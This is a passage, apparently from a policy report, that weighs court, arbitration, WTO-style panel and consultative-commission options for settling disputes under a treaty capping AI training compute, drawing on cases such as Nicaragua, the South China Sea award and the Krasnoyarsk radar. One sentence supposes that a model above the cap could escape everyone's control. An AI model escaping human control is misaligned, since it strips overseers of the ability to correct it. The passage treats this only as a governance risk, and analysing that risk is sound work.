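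In the model, distrust of a tribunal also weakens the clause. Suppose judges blame the right state three times out of four. Outsiders then discount the verdict, so the loser suffers 7.5 instead of 10 and the winner, who may be guilty, suffers 2.5. On average the violator loses 6.25 and the innocent party 3.75. The total is still 10, but the clause deters less, and the state less likely to cheat has less reason to want it. Guzman concludes that more accurate tribunals would make such clauses more common.

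He expects dispute settlement clauses to be more common in multilateral treaties than in bilateral ones. When a ruling exposes a violator, every other party learns something useful about the violator's reliability, which offsets part of the violator's loss.

### How often treaties contain a clause

Guzman surveyed 100 treaties from the May 1998 and earlier volumes of the United Nations Treaty Series. He counted a dispute settlement clause as mandatory only if the parties had agreed in advance to let a disinterested outsider decide their disputes, which excluded promises to negotiate or conciliate. Only 20 treaties had a mandatory clause, and 12 of those were bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors and compensate them for seized property. This fits his model, since compensation transfers money instead of destroying value, but the survey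 covers one short period and too few treaties to test his prediction about security.

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist, built a larger and more careful sample. In the working paper *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2009) explains that she drew agreements at random from the same treaty series, under headings for economics, the environment, human rights and security. She excluded agreements between a state and an international organisation and those that only arranged further negotiations. At least two trained coders read each text. Separate coders recorded the problem the agreement was meant to solve, so that knowing its clauses would not bias them. The sample in the working paper had 145 agreements, 25 of them on security, and later grew to 234, with 47 on security.

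*If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions* (Koremenos, 2007) reports that about half of international agreements have some provision on disputes. Koremenos's 2016 book, *The Continent of International Law*, puts the share at under a third for environmental agreements and about twice that for human rights agreements. These figures imply that roughly half of the remaining agreements, on economics and security combined, have a provision. The provisions range from encouraging friendly negotiations to requiring adjudication.

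Security agreements stand out more clearly in Koremenos's figures on punishment. Only 8 of the 47 security agreements (17%) have a formal punishment provision, compared with 47 of the 103 economic agreements (46%). Even the 17% relies on a broad definition, because she counts a right to complain to the Security Council as a punishment provision. She argues that negotiators sometimes leave punishment out on purpose. In her view, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty understood that a violator would suffer consequences, and left the means to be settled informally.

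### Do the two accounts conflict?

Koremenos found that states are more likely to include a dispute provision when they are uncertain about the future, when each has an incentive to cheat while the other complies, or when a government may later be tempted to abandon its own plan. The finding about cheating is in tension with Guzman's model, in which a larger gain from cheating makes a breach more likely, and so makes a clause that adds to the losses from each breach less attractive.

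Koremenos and Guzman disagree partly because they use different definitions. Koremenos counts a consultation clause as a dispute settlement provision, while Guzman does not. States that fear cheating could well write more consultation clauses and fewer compulsory dispute settlement clauses, which would make both researchers right. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a consultation clause, fits this pattern.

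But the different definitions do not explain all of the discrepancy. In *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, Koremenos (2008) found that settling disputes is the task states most often delegate to another body, frequently an existing court or tribunal. States were more likely to delegate to an outside body when cheating was a serious problem. Friendly consultations cannot account for that result, because they involve no outside body. Some of these agreements may still require both parties' consent before a case can start, and Guzman would not count those.

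Investment treaties probably explain more of the difference. A government has a strong incentive to seize a foreign mine once a company has built it, so Koremenos's coders would record a problem of cheating, as they did for a treaty between France and Mauritius in her 2009 sample. But the sums are small compared with a state's survival, and a tribunal can award money. Guzman's model also predicts a dispute settlement clause in these treaties. States can therefore have an incentive to cheat even when the stakes are not high, and Koremenos's coders found cheating problems in 24% of security agreements, slightly below the 27% for the whole sample. Her results do not show that states accept judges where a breach could threaten their survival.

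### What governments did after being sued

Before Australia and New Zealand sued over its nuclear tests, France had tried to protect itself by excluding disputes connected with national defence from its 1966 declaration accepting the authority of the International Court of Justice. The two claimants also relied on a 1928 treaty on peaceful settlement, to which France still belonged. France refused to appear. In January 1974, while the cases were still open, it ended its declaration and left the treaty. It then announced that it would move its tests underground after that summer. The Court held in December that these public statements bound France and that nothing remained to decide.

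Australia and New Zealand got most of what they wanted, but France withdrew its general consent to the Court's jurisdiction and has never restored it. It's hard to say how far the lawsuit influenced France's decision to stop atmospheric testing, because France was also under diplomatic pressure and had been preparing to test underground.

The United States reacted similarly to the Nicaragua case. Three days before Nicaragua filed it in April 1984, Washington tried to exclude disputes about Central America from the Court's jurisdiction with immediate effect. The Court held it to the six months' notice in its declaration accepting that jurisdiction. After losing on jurisdiction, the United States stopped taking part, and in October 1985 it gave notice that it was ending the declaration. The Court ruled in June 1986 that the United States had acted unlawfully by supporting the contras and mining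 Nicaraguan harbours. Congress approved another $100 million for the contras that year. Nicaragua was still seeking compensation when a new government, friendlier to Washington, dropped the case in 1991.

The United States had been willing to use the International Court of Justice itself. It sued Iran in 1979 for holding American diplomats hostage and won the following year, relying partly on the 1955 Treaty of Amity between the two countries. Iran later sued the United States under the same treaty for destroying Iranian oil platforms. In 2003 the Court rejected the American defence that the attacks were necessary for US security, but it also rejected Iran's claim because it found no breach of the treaty's protection of commerce.

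Iran sued again in 2016 over frozen assets and in 2018 over renewed sanctions. On 3 October 2018 the Court ordered the United States to let through humanitarian goods and parts for civil aircraft. The United States announced the same day that it was ending the treaty. The termination took effect a year later and did not stop the pending cases. In March 2023 the Court found in the 2016 case that the United States had breached the treaty in its treatment of several Iranian companies, but ruled that it lacked jurisdiction over the largest claim, which concerned the assets of Iran's central bank.

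Britain and Pakistan both narrowed their consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction after winning cases there. The Court dismissed the Marshall Islands' claims against both countries on the same day in October 2016. In February 2017, Britain excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consented and took part. Pakistan excluded national security matters the next month. Since both governments had won, fear of losing is a poor explanation. They seem to have objected to having a court examine their nuclear policy at all, which supports the argument about control.

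### Wars that reached the Court anyway

Even so, judges now hear cases about wars fairly often. Many claimants use Article IX of the 1948 Genocide Convention, which lets either party to a dispute go to the Court. Bosnia sued Yugoslavia under it in 1993, during the Bosnian war. In 2007 the Court found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it ordered no compensation. The recent cases against Myanmar, Israel and Rwanda also rely on the Genocide Convention. Georgia sued Russia under the racial discrimination convention during their 2008 war, and Armenia and Azerbaijan sued each other under it in 2021.

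Ukraine's case against Russia under the Genocide Convention shows the reach and limits of these clauses. Russia justified its 2022 invasion partly by accusing Ukraine of genocide in the Donbas. Ukraine replied that it had committed none and that Russia was abusing the convention by using it as a pretext. Within three weeks of the invasion, the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia continued them. In February 2024, the Court held that the convention does not cover the legality of the invasion, and allowed only the question of whether Ukraine had committed genocide to proceed.

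These cases are evidence against the claim that states cannot litigate vital interests. They also show that claimants value something other than a quick remedy, perhaps an official finding or a way to rally support. But the defendants had joined human rights treaties, in some cases decades earlier, without ever agreeing to have judges review their wars, and they probably did not expect opponents to use the treaties this way. States that foresaw a risk could protect themselves with a reservation. The United Arab Emirates had entered one to Article IX, and in May 2025 the Court threw out Sudan's case accusing the Emirates of complicity in genocide.

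The claimants also had to present each war as a dispute under a treaty on another subject. A court that can rule on genocide but not on an invasion may decide only the less important part of a dispute. Trade treaties raise a related problem, because many let a state invoke a national security exception.

### Which reasons apply to AI

Article IX passed unnoticed, but negotiators of an AI cap would know they were writing a court clause for a security treaty. The argument about control would apply fully to the United States and China. Few countries could train a model using anywhere near 10^26 operations, so most parties could accuse others of breaking the cap with little risk of facing the same charge. In Guzman's terms, the likely defendants would have little reason to accept a clause unless they received something in return, though they might find it more attractive as a way to sue each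 other.

Whether a compulsory adjudication clause is worthwhile also depends on what governments think the cap is for. If they see AI as a contest for military advantage, a breach mostly shifts power from one side to the other, so the joint harm is small and the clause's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. But if they believe a model above the cap could escape everyone's control, a breach endangers the violator too, and the joint harm could be so large that even a slight deterrent would justify the clause.

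A compulsory adjudication clause would deter some breaches much better than others. In the counting dispute, State A gains a little extra compute by reading "training run" narrowly, and the prospect of a public ruling might well persuade it to ask first. If State A builds a hidden data centre, it expects nobody to find out. A government willing to risk discovery would probably not be deterred by the added risk of a judgment several years later.

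In the measurement dispute, most of the secrets belong to State A, the accused. Its data-centre logs may reveal how it trains its models as well as how much computing it used. State A would worry more about what a hearing might disclose to a competitor than about losing. Private hearings would partly address this concern, but only if State B's representatives could not read everything the judges read.

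The late declaration raises almost none of these fears, because State C has already admitted its failure. State C might still refuse a court clause to avoid being sued over a staff shortage.

A court clause in the main text of an AI treaty could also lead a state to leave the whole treaty. The United States ended its Treaty of Amity with Iran because it no longer wanted to be bound by the court clause, and it lost little by doing so because relations had collapsed long before. A state that left an AI treaty for the same reason would no longer be bound by the cap. If the clause were in a separate protocol, as it is for the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, a state could reject the Court's jurisdiction while remaining bound by the cap.

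## Arbitration and trade-style panels

Governments that will not let the International Court of Justice hear a dispute sometimes accept arbitration instead. Each side usually picks at least one arbitrator, and the two sides can agree to keep the case documents secret. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses dispute panels, which closely resemble arbitration. The panels work to fixed deadlines, and the WTO checks afterwards whether the losing side has complied.

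### Starting an arbitration against an unwilling state

If an arbitration clause requires each side to appoint an arbitrator, a respondent can block the case by refusing to appoint one. In 2000, Mexico requested a panel under the North American Free Trade Agreement on its sugar exports to the United States, but never got one because the United States would not cooperate in appointing the panellists. *Barriers to Panel Composition in RTA Dispute Settlement* examines this kind of "panel blocking" in regional trade agreements and proposes treaty wording to prevent it.

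Annex VII of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea provides for tribunals of five arbitrators. The claimant names one when it files, and the respondent has 30 days to name another. The two sides have 60 days from filing to agree on the remaining three. If either deadline passes, the claimant can ask the President of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a standing court in Hamburg, to make the missing appointments.

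The arbitrators set their own procedure, normally an exchange of written arguments followed by a hearing. They can proceed if one side doesn't take part, but they must satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is sound in fact and law. Their award is binding, and neither side can appeal unless both agreed to an appeal procedure beforehand. If the loser ignores the award, the winner cannot take the matter to the Security Council under Article 94 of the UN Charter, which covers only judgments of the International Court of Justice.

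Most of these tribunals rely on the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, an office that helps tribunals run and has no bench of its own. It has served 14 of the 15 Annex VII tribunals, according to its *PCA Publishes Contribution to 2026 Report of United Nations Secretary-General on Oceans* (2026). Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 251 cases for the year, but only eight were arbitrations between states. Foreign investors brought another 116 against governments, and 119 arose from contracts involving a state or other public body.

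States can arbitrate in near-complete secrecy. Qatar began a case against Bahrain in 2018 under the constitution of the Universal Postal Union, whose rules make the proceedings confidential. The Permanent Court of Arbitration has published the arbitrators' names and the legal basis of the claim, but nothing about the arguments. In such confidential proceedings, the opposing state normally still sees the evidence, although the public does not.

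The parties to an arbitration can decide how quickly it proceeds. The European Union challenged a British ban on fishing for sandeels, and the tribunal ruled in April 2025, 161 days after its appointment. In another recent case between states, the parties asked for an award within 60 days.

A determined respondent can still delay arbitration by taking part in it. In April 2019, Ukraine filed a case over Russia's seizure of three Ukrainian naval vessels. Russia had two arbitrators removed for lack of independence and impartiality, then challenged one of the replacements and the composition of the tribunal as a whole. By the end of 2025, the tribunal had not held its main hearing.

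### The opt-out for military activities

Article 298 of the law of the sea convention lets a state exclude certain subjects from compulsory procedures by making a declaration at any time. These include sea boundaries, military activities, some law enforcement, and matters the Security Council is handling. China and Russia have excluded military activities, and the United States has never joined the convention.

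The tribunal, rather than the state that opted out, decides which activities count as military. In the naval vessels case, the arbitrators unanimously found in 2022 that the confrontation at sea was a military activity but that Russia's treatment of the ships and sailors after the arrest was not. They postponed deciding exactly when the military activity ended.

A similar opt-out could remove much of an AI treaty from arbitration, since the same chips can train military or civilian models. The opt-out would probably not help State A in the counting dispute if a company had trained the model and was selling it to the public. State A would have a much better argument for invoking it in a dispute over a hidden data centre, particularly if its armed forces owned the building.

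### Two cases in which the respondent stayed away

The Philippines began an Annex VII case against China in January 2013 over their rights in the South China Sea. China refused to take part, so the President of the Hamburg tribunal appointed an arbitrator on its behalf, along with the three arbitrators the parties were supposed to choose together. The Philippines paid China's share of the costs. China argued in public that the dispute was really about who owned the islands and where the sea boundary lay. The convention doesn't cover ownership of land, and China had excluded boundary disputes in 2006.

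The arbitrators treated those public statements as an objection and rejected most of it, but avoided ruling on ownership or drawing a boundary. In July 2016 they found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources throughout the "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the sea on Chinese maps. They applied the military exclusion to a stand-off between Chinese ships and Philippine marines at Second Thomas Shoal, and so declined to rule on it. They did rule on China's construction of an artificial island at Mischief Reef, because China had described the work as civilian.

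China called the award null and void and kept its artificial islands. In 2023 and 2024 its coast guard used water cannon against Philippine boats supplying the marines at Second Thomas Shoal. The award had more influence on third countries. Indonesia cited it against China's claims in a 2020 note to the United Nations, and the United States endorsed its main findings the same year.

The Netherlands had more success with Russia. In September 2013, after activists from the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship, tried to climb an oil platform, Russian forces seized the ship and detained all 30 people on board. The Netherlands started an Annex VII arbitration within weeks and asked the Hamburg tribunal for an interim order. In November the tribunal ordered Russia to release the ship and the people in return for a €3.6 million bond. Russia rejected the proceedings, citing its exclusion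 of law enforcement disputes, but it freed the activists under a domestic amnesty in December and released the ship the following year.

The arbitrators later held that Russia's exclusion could cover only law enforcement concerning fisheries and marine research. They found the seizure unlawful in 2015, and in 2017 they ordered Russia to pay about €5.4 million. Russia had boycotted the whole case, but in 2019 it agreed to settle for €2.7 million, which it paid. Russia had little reason to keep the ship, and the two governments could compromise on a sum of money, whereas China would have had to give up territory it considers its own.

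### How a WTO dispute proceeds

The WTO has handled far more disputes between governments than any arbitral body. Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste (2020), in *Informing WTO Reform*, counted 623 between January 1995 and July 2020, treating each pair of opponents as a separate dispute. The International Court of Justice had dealt with 178 since 1947.

A government that joins the WTO accepts this procedure for all disputes under the organisation's main agreements. The steps and limits below come from the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994).

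| Stage | What happens | Official time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | The two governments negotiate in confidence | 60 days, after which the complainant can request a panel |
| Panel | Usually three panellists decide the facts and the law | Six months, or nine at most from the panel's creation |
| Appeal | Three members of the Appellate Body review points of law | 60 days, or 90 at most |
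| Time to comply | The loser changes the measure that broke the rules | Normally no more than 15 months |
| Compliance review | The original panel, if possible, decides whether the change is enough | 90 days |

If the loser still fails to comply, the complainant can ask for permission to retaliate, usually with tariffs. The WTO gave the European Union such permission in a dispute over American duties on Spanish olives, according to *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*.

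The respondent in a WTO dispute has few ways to stop the process. It can block the creation of a panel once, but at the next meeting the members must create the panel unless they decide by consensus not to, a rule called reverse consensus. If the two sides then cannot agree on panellists within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to appoint them. Reverse consensus also applies to the panel's report, which members adopt unless everyone present, including the winning government, opposes adoption.

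Before 1995, members could adopt a panel report only by consensus, so the loser could veto it. Hoekman and his co-authors explain that the United States, which had often won cases only to have the reports blocked, pushed for automatic adoption and strict deadlines. In return, other countries expected it to stop imposing trade penalties on its own authority under Section 301 of the US Trade Act.

Disputes generally take longer than the official limits. The WTO's *Resolving disputes* (2015) reported that the panel stage took about 14 months and that most appeals finished within three. The Cato Institute's *Trade Justice Delayed Trade Justice Denied* reported that, in a case about South Korean washing machines, the panel took 779 days from its creation to its published report, and the appeal took 141. South Korea asked for consultations in August 2013, and the American deadline for compliance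 expired in December 2017.

### Appeals to a body with no members

The Appellate Body is supposed to have seven members, three of whom hear each case. It has had too few members to hear an appeal since December 2019, because the United States has blocked every appointment. Reverse consensus does not apply to appointments, so a single government can prevent them.

Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed filling the Appellate Body's vacancies for the 102nd time on 24 November 2026, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never negotiated, and has listed 56 examples. METI, Japan's trade ministry, records other American complaints, including that the body treated its own reports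 as precedent and ignored the 90-day limit. The complaint about deadlines is accurate but one-sided, since Hoekman and his co-authors found that panels exceeded their own deadlines by more.

Members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can therefore appeal to the empty Appellate Body and leave the report without legal force indefinitely, which restores the veto that reverse consensus had removed. Indonesia did this after losing to the European Union over its restrictions on raw material exports, as the EU (2026) complained in February. The United States did the same after a panel ruled on 30 January 2026 that tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act unlawfully favoured domestic products, according to *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026).

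Other WTO members have built a partial substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which they promise to send appeals against each other to arbitrators instead of the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members. In 2022, arbitrators took less than three months to decide the first appeal, about Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. The arrangement covered 61 WTO members and 60% of world trade by April 2026, according to the EU (2026). China belongs to it, but the United States and Indonesia do not.

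Wider reform is making little headway. The four negotiating tracks that the WTO (2026) described in October do not include dispute settlement, which members are discussing separately in information sessions. One session considered making panel reports final, which would abolish appeals and so end appeals into the void. The title of the Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) reflects the mood fairly well.

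### The security exception

A trade panel faces a further obstacle when a government pleads national security. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, permits a government to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also relate to nuclear materials or to trade in arms and other military supplies, or be taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

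Governments disagree about how far the words "it considers" in Article XXI put such action beyond review. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls and warned that almost anything could count as a contribution to war potential. The other members rejected its complaint without settling the scope of the exception. No panel ruled on the article until *Russia – Traffic in Transit* in 2019.

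Russia had restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan after its annexation of Crimea. It argued that the panel could not examine the restrictions because a state invoking Article XXI is the only judge of its own security. The United States largely agreed, while China favoured review but urged "extreme caution". The panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed. A state has wide freedom to judge what its security requires, but it must act in good faith, and its measure must have a plausible link to the danger. Russia still won the case because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

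Later panels applied the test more strictly. In 2020 a panel rejected Saudi Arabia's claim that its fear of terrorism justified failing to prosecute a company that pirated Qatari sports broadcasts. In December 2022, other panels ruled against the 2018 US tariffs on steel and aluminium and against a US requirement that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". They found no emergency grave enough to justify either measure. The United States appealed these rulings in January 2023, so they have no legal force.

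### China's complaint about AI chips

The closest existing case to an AI dispute concerns the export controls the United States introduced in October 2022 on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. China requested WTO consultations that December. It argued that the controls discriminate against it and are really meant to preserve America's technological lead. China has since expanded its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025. The United States replied that the controls protect its national security and that the WTO cannot review them.

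Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, considers the legal case over US chip export controls surprisingly close. After the steel rulings, the United States would struggle to show an emergency in international relations. Jaffe thinks it would do better under the exception for military supplies, because the Chinese military has obtained commercial Nvidia chips despite the controls. That defence is also uncertain, because no panel has interpreted the exception in detail.

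It may stay uncertain for a long time. China could have asked for a panel in February 2023, but Jaffe reports that the case has still not reached one. A likely reason is that the United States could block any ruling against it by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal. China also restricts some of its own exports, such as rare earths, and may not want a strict reading of the exception because other countries could use that reading against it.

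Both governments have meanwhile acted outside the WTO. In November 2026 the United States extended its licensing rules to cover chip shipments to companies in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, to stop the chips from being diverted to China. Beijing called this economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

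An AI treaty with the wording of Article XXI would risk the same stalemate. Any party could say it considered a forbidden training run necessary for its security, and under the 2019 test a panel would give that judgment considerable deference. Negotiators would do better to leave out such an exception, or to list the permitted activities precisely enough for a panel to check.

### The counting dispute before a panel

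Suppose the AI treaty copies the WTO procedure and the treaty's appeal body has members. State B sends State A a written request for consultations that identifies the disputed training run and the article that sets the cap. After 60 days without a settlement, State B asks for a panel. State A can block the request once, as the United States did when Brazil requested a panel in November 2026. At the next meeting, State B's support for its own request is enough to establish the panel. If the two governments cannot agree on panellists, the head of the treaty's secretariat appoints them.

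The panel, like the Court, would have little fact-finding to do. WTO panels show the parties a draft before finalising their findings, which would be useful here. If the panel took the middle course of counting only the synthetic text used in training, State A's engineers could respond to the draft by showing how much they had discarded.

State A would also rely on a WTO rule that rulings cannot add to or diminish the members' obligations. The treaty doesn't mention synthetic data, so State A could argue that counting it would create a new obligation, much as the United States says the Appellate Body has done. State B could cite the same rule and answer that leaving synthetic data out would diminish the cap. The rule does not help the panel choose between these arguments, and the losing state could cite it to object to the ruling.

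On the official timetable, State B would have a final ruling in about 15 months, including an appeal. At the pace the WTO reported in 2015, the ruling would take about 20 months, still far less than the four to seven years likely at the International Court of Justice. State A might then have up to 15 months to comply, long enough for four more 100-day runs, unless the treaty required it to adopt the new counting method immediately.

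WTO remedies normally apply only to the future, so a government that loses a tariff case has to remove the tariff but does not have to refund what it collected. Under the same approach, State A would count synthetic data in its next training run but keep the model it had already trained. If negotiators wanted unlawful models to be deleted or locked away, they would have to write that power into the treaty.

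### What depends on trade

Automatic panels, outside appointment of panelists, draft reports and compliance monitoring could all work in an AI treaty, since none of them depends on the subject being trade. But governments might not accept them. Large trading countries both bring and face complaints, so each has some reason to want a system that works. An AI cap would lack that balance because only a few states would be likely defendants.

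The WTO's final remedy, retaliation, would work badly in an AI treaty. Retaliation must be equivalent to the harm, which arbitrators in trade disputes can estimate in lost exports. In the counting dispute, literal equivalence would let State B exceed the cap by the same 3.7 × 10^24 operations, which would restore the balance between the two governments but produce a second model above the limit. Even in trade, Hoekman and his co-authors observe, a government can in practice accept retaliation and keep breaking the rules. Other countries can tolerate that more easily in a dispute over washing machines than in one over AI models above the cap.

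Trade stakes are also easy to divide because governments can halve a tariff, phase it out or exchange it for something else. A panel report helps them settle by showing who has the stronger case. In November 2026, China and Türkiye asked for more time to negotiate before WTO members considered a report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles.

State A and State B might agree on something similar, because the overshoot is small. State A could promise to stay under the cap by the same amount next time. That would probably satisfy State B if it mainly wants to keep level with its rival, but not if it fears any single model above the cap.

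## Consultative commissions in US-Soviet and US-Russian arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union set up consultative commissions of their own delegates to handle disputes over whether either had broken a nuclear arms treaty, and never let judges or arbitrators decide the question. No third party sits on such a commission, nobody votes, and the public learns very little about its work. A commission reaches a conclusion only if every member accepts it, so a government accused of cheating risks far less there than in court.

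### The Standing Consultative Commission

The first commission came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, and an Interim Agreement limited launchers for such missiles. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty provided for a Standing Consultative Commission, which the two countries created that December.

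Under the U.S. and Soviet governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972), each side appointed a commissioner, a deputy and whatever staff it needed. The Standing Consultative Commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. Under its regulations, the commissioners took turns in the chair and could form working groups and write to each other between sessions. Neither could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

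Either side could raise questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a government could ask about unclear activity without alleging a breach. It could also complain of unintended interference with its satellites, volunteer information or propose amendments.

The commissioners had little freedom. The President decided which complaints the American side would raise, and a senior intelligence officer advised the delegation on protecting its sources. According to Everard's *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation*, Soviet delegates delivered prepared statements and reported to Moscow daily.

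The commission could still write binding rules when both governments agreed. Its first task was to work out how each side should dismantle surplus weapons. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) records that the delegates began in spring 1973 and finished two protocols in June 1974, and that the governments signed them in Moscow on 3 July.

### Complaints settled quietly

The commission first discussed compliance complaints at a special session in early 1975. By 1979 the United States had raised eight questions and the Soviet Union six. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) includes a State Department account of each.

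In one case, the United States saw signs in 1973 and 1974 that a Soviet air-defence radar was tracking long-range missiles during test flights. The ABM Treaty banned testing such radars for missile defence. The Soviet side denied doing this, but the activity stopped shortly after the United States complained, and nobody ever decided whether it had been a breach.

The United States similarly backed down. From 1973 it put large prefabricated shelters over some missile silos during construction work, and the Soviet Union complained that they hid the silos from its satellites. The United States replied that the shelters only kept out the weather, but it cut the size of the shelters by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979, while maintaining that it had complied all along.

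Another case resembles the late declaration. By early 1976 the Soviet Union was supposed to dismantle 51 old launchers to make room for new ones on submarines. It missed the deadline for 41 of them and admitted this before the United States could complain. It promised to finish by 1 June and not to start sea trials of any more submarines with replacement launchers until then, and it kept both promises.

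The commission did less well with a dispute about the meaning of a term. The Interim Agreement banned converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the negotiators had not agreed on what counted as heavy. The United States announced its own definition on the last day of the talks, and the Soviet Union rejected it. When the Soviet Union deployed a large new missile, the SS-19, the United States raised the matter but accepted that the text did not prohibit it. The commission passed the question to the negotiators of the next treaty, SALT II, who agreed on a weight limit in 1979. In the counting dispute, a commission might likewise have to wait for new treaty language.

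### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Such a radar could help run a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty prohibited.

*Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) describes what followed in the commission, drawing on a leaked secret report. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, called the radar a violation and asked the Soviet Union to stop building it until the two sides settled the matter. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge "groundless" and said the radar would track spacecraft. Ellis answered that it faced the wrong way to follow Soviet manned launches and resembled radars that Moscow itself had identified as early-warning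 stations.

Ellis was right, and at least some Soviet officials knew it. One of them, Vitaly Katayev, wrote in an internal note of December 1986, since published by George Washington University, that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. Moscow still denied any violation in July 1988, when it offered to dismantle the radar if Washington promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

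By then the United States had been publicly accusing the Soviet Union for years. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said Krasnoyarsk had become "very much a matter of 'face'", with the Americans determined to extract an admission that the Soviets were determined not to give. A private complaint would have been easier for the Soviets to concede, but the United States had tried that first, without success.

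Pressure from outside the commission got the Soviet Union to give up the Krasnoyarsk radar. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) warned that the United States would conclude no new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood, and threatened to declare a material breach, which can justify suspending a treaty. The two foreign ministers also discussed compromises directly, as the U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* shows. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev promised to dismantle the station unconditionally. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station was an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Demolition had begun by May 1990.

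Judges would probably have found a violation much sooner, since the treaty was clear and a radar that size was impossible to hide. But the Soviet Union would have had to accept their jurisdiction, and a judgment alone would not have removed the radar.

### Three later commissions

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its Special Verification Commission had to "resolve" compliance questions, whereas the earlier commission had only to "consider" them, but the treaty provided no way to break a deadlock. The talks remained confidential, but according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, documents recording results were public unless both sides agreed otherwise.

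The INF Treaty also allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to carry out inspections on each other's territory, which left the delegates many practical questions to settle. In December 1989 they completed a detailed agreement on matters such as inspectors' equipment, transport and meals. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined the commission, and in November 1998 the five states signed seven more agreements, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Implementation Agreements* (1998).

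START I, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces, created the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. Its 2010 successor, New START, replaced that body with the Bilateral Consultative Commission. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that both commissions worked by consensus. Both treaties let a party ask the commission whether their rules covered a new kind of strategic weapon. A similar provision would be useful in an AI treaty when developers invent a new way of training models.

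| Commission | Treaty | Main change from its predecessor | How it lost its role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission | ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement, 1972 | First of its kind | The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 |
| Special Verification Commission | INF Treaty, 1987 | Duty to "resolve" questions; results normally public | The treaty ended in August 2019 |
| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | START I, 1991 | Could consider new kinds of strategic weapon | The treaty expired in December 2009 |
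| Bilateral Consultative Commission | New START, 2010 | Two members again, after START I had grown to five parties | The treaty expired in February 2026 |

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

In 2013 the United States began telling Russia privately that a new Russian cruise missile violated the INF Treaty. It made the accusation public in July 2014 but did not call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission until October 2016. The commission met that November for the first time in more than a decade. Russia denied the accusation and made three of its own (Reif, 2016, *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*). It claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire banned missiles, that some American target missiles resembled banned ones, and that armed drones were equivalent to cruise missiles.

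The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reports no progress at that meeting. Days before the commission met again in December 2017, Russia's deputy foreign minister warned that new American sanctions might derail the session, according to TASS's *New US sanctions likely to derail SVC's meeting on INF Treaty* (2017).

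For several years the two governments disagreed even about which missile they were discussing. According to the Arms Control Association's *Are We Nearing the End of the INF Treaty?*, Russia said it lacked the information to identify the missile, while the State Department said it had supplied "more than enough". Washington did not publish the Russian designation, 9M729, until late 2017.

In January 2019 Russia displayed a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres, just under the limit of 500. The United States answered that nobody could judge a missile's range from a stationary display. As in the measurement dispute, the two sides agreed on the limit but disagreed about a figure close to it, and they had no neutral body to measure the range.

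The White House counted more than 30 meetings with Russia about its compliance with the INF Treaty in almost six years, most of them outside the treaty's Special Verification Commission. The United States suspended its obligations on 2 February 2019 and left the treaty six months later.

### New START without its commission

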